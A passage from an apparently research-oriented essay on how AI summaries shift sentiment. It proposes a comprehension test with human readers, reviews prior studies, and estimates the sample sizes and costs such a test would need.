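A summary can also pass this test when a sentiment score would flag it. In one of Alessa and colleagues' examples, a customer praises a Samsung tablet's apps and looks, complains about its storage and battery, and returns it. GPT-3.5's summary keeps the main complaints and the return but less of the praise, so the classifier records a shift from neutral to negative. A shopper who read either the review or the summary could explain why the customer returned the tablet.

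None of the main studies of tone in AI summaries ran such a test. Khatiwada and colleagues asked about feelings and trust, the review study's questions were about purchases, and Xia and colleagues' browser audit had no readers. Moreno-Medina and colleagues came close when they had people retell the police shooting, but the researchers wrote the versions of the story themselves. *Fane at SemEval-2025 Task 10* used GPT-4o in place of a human reader, but its task was to identify how an article portrayed someone, not what had happened.

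The test need not be expensive. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in correct answers from 90% to 80%, researchers would need about 200 people per group. With 45 per group, as in the FEMA experiment, they could reliably detect only a drop to about 67% or lower. Khatiwada and colleagues paid roughly $3.75 per response, so three groups of 200 would cost about $2,250 at the same rate. The results would be more convincing if each person read several short articles, since a single article might be unusually easy or hard to summarize.
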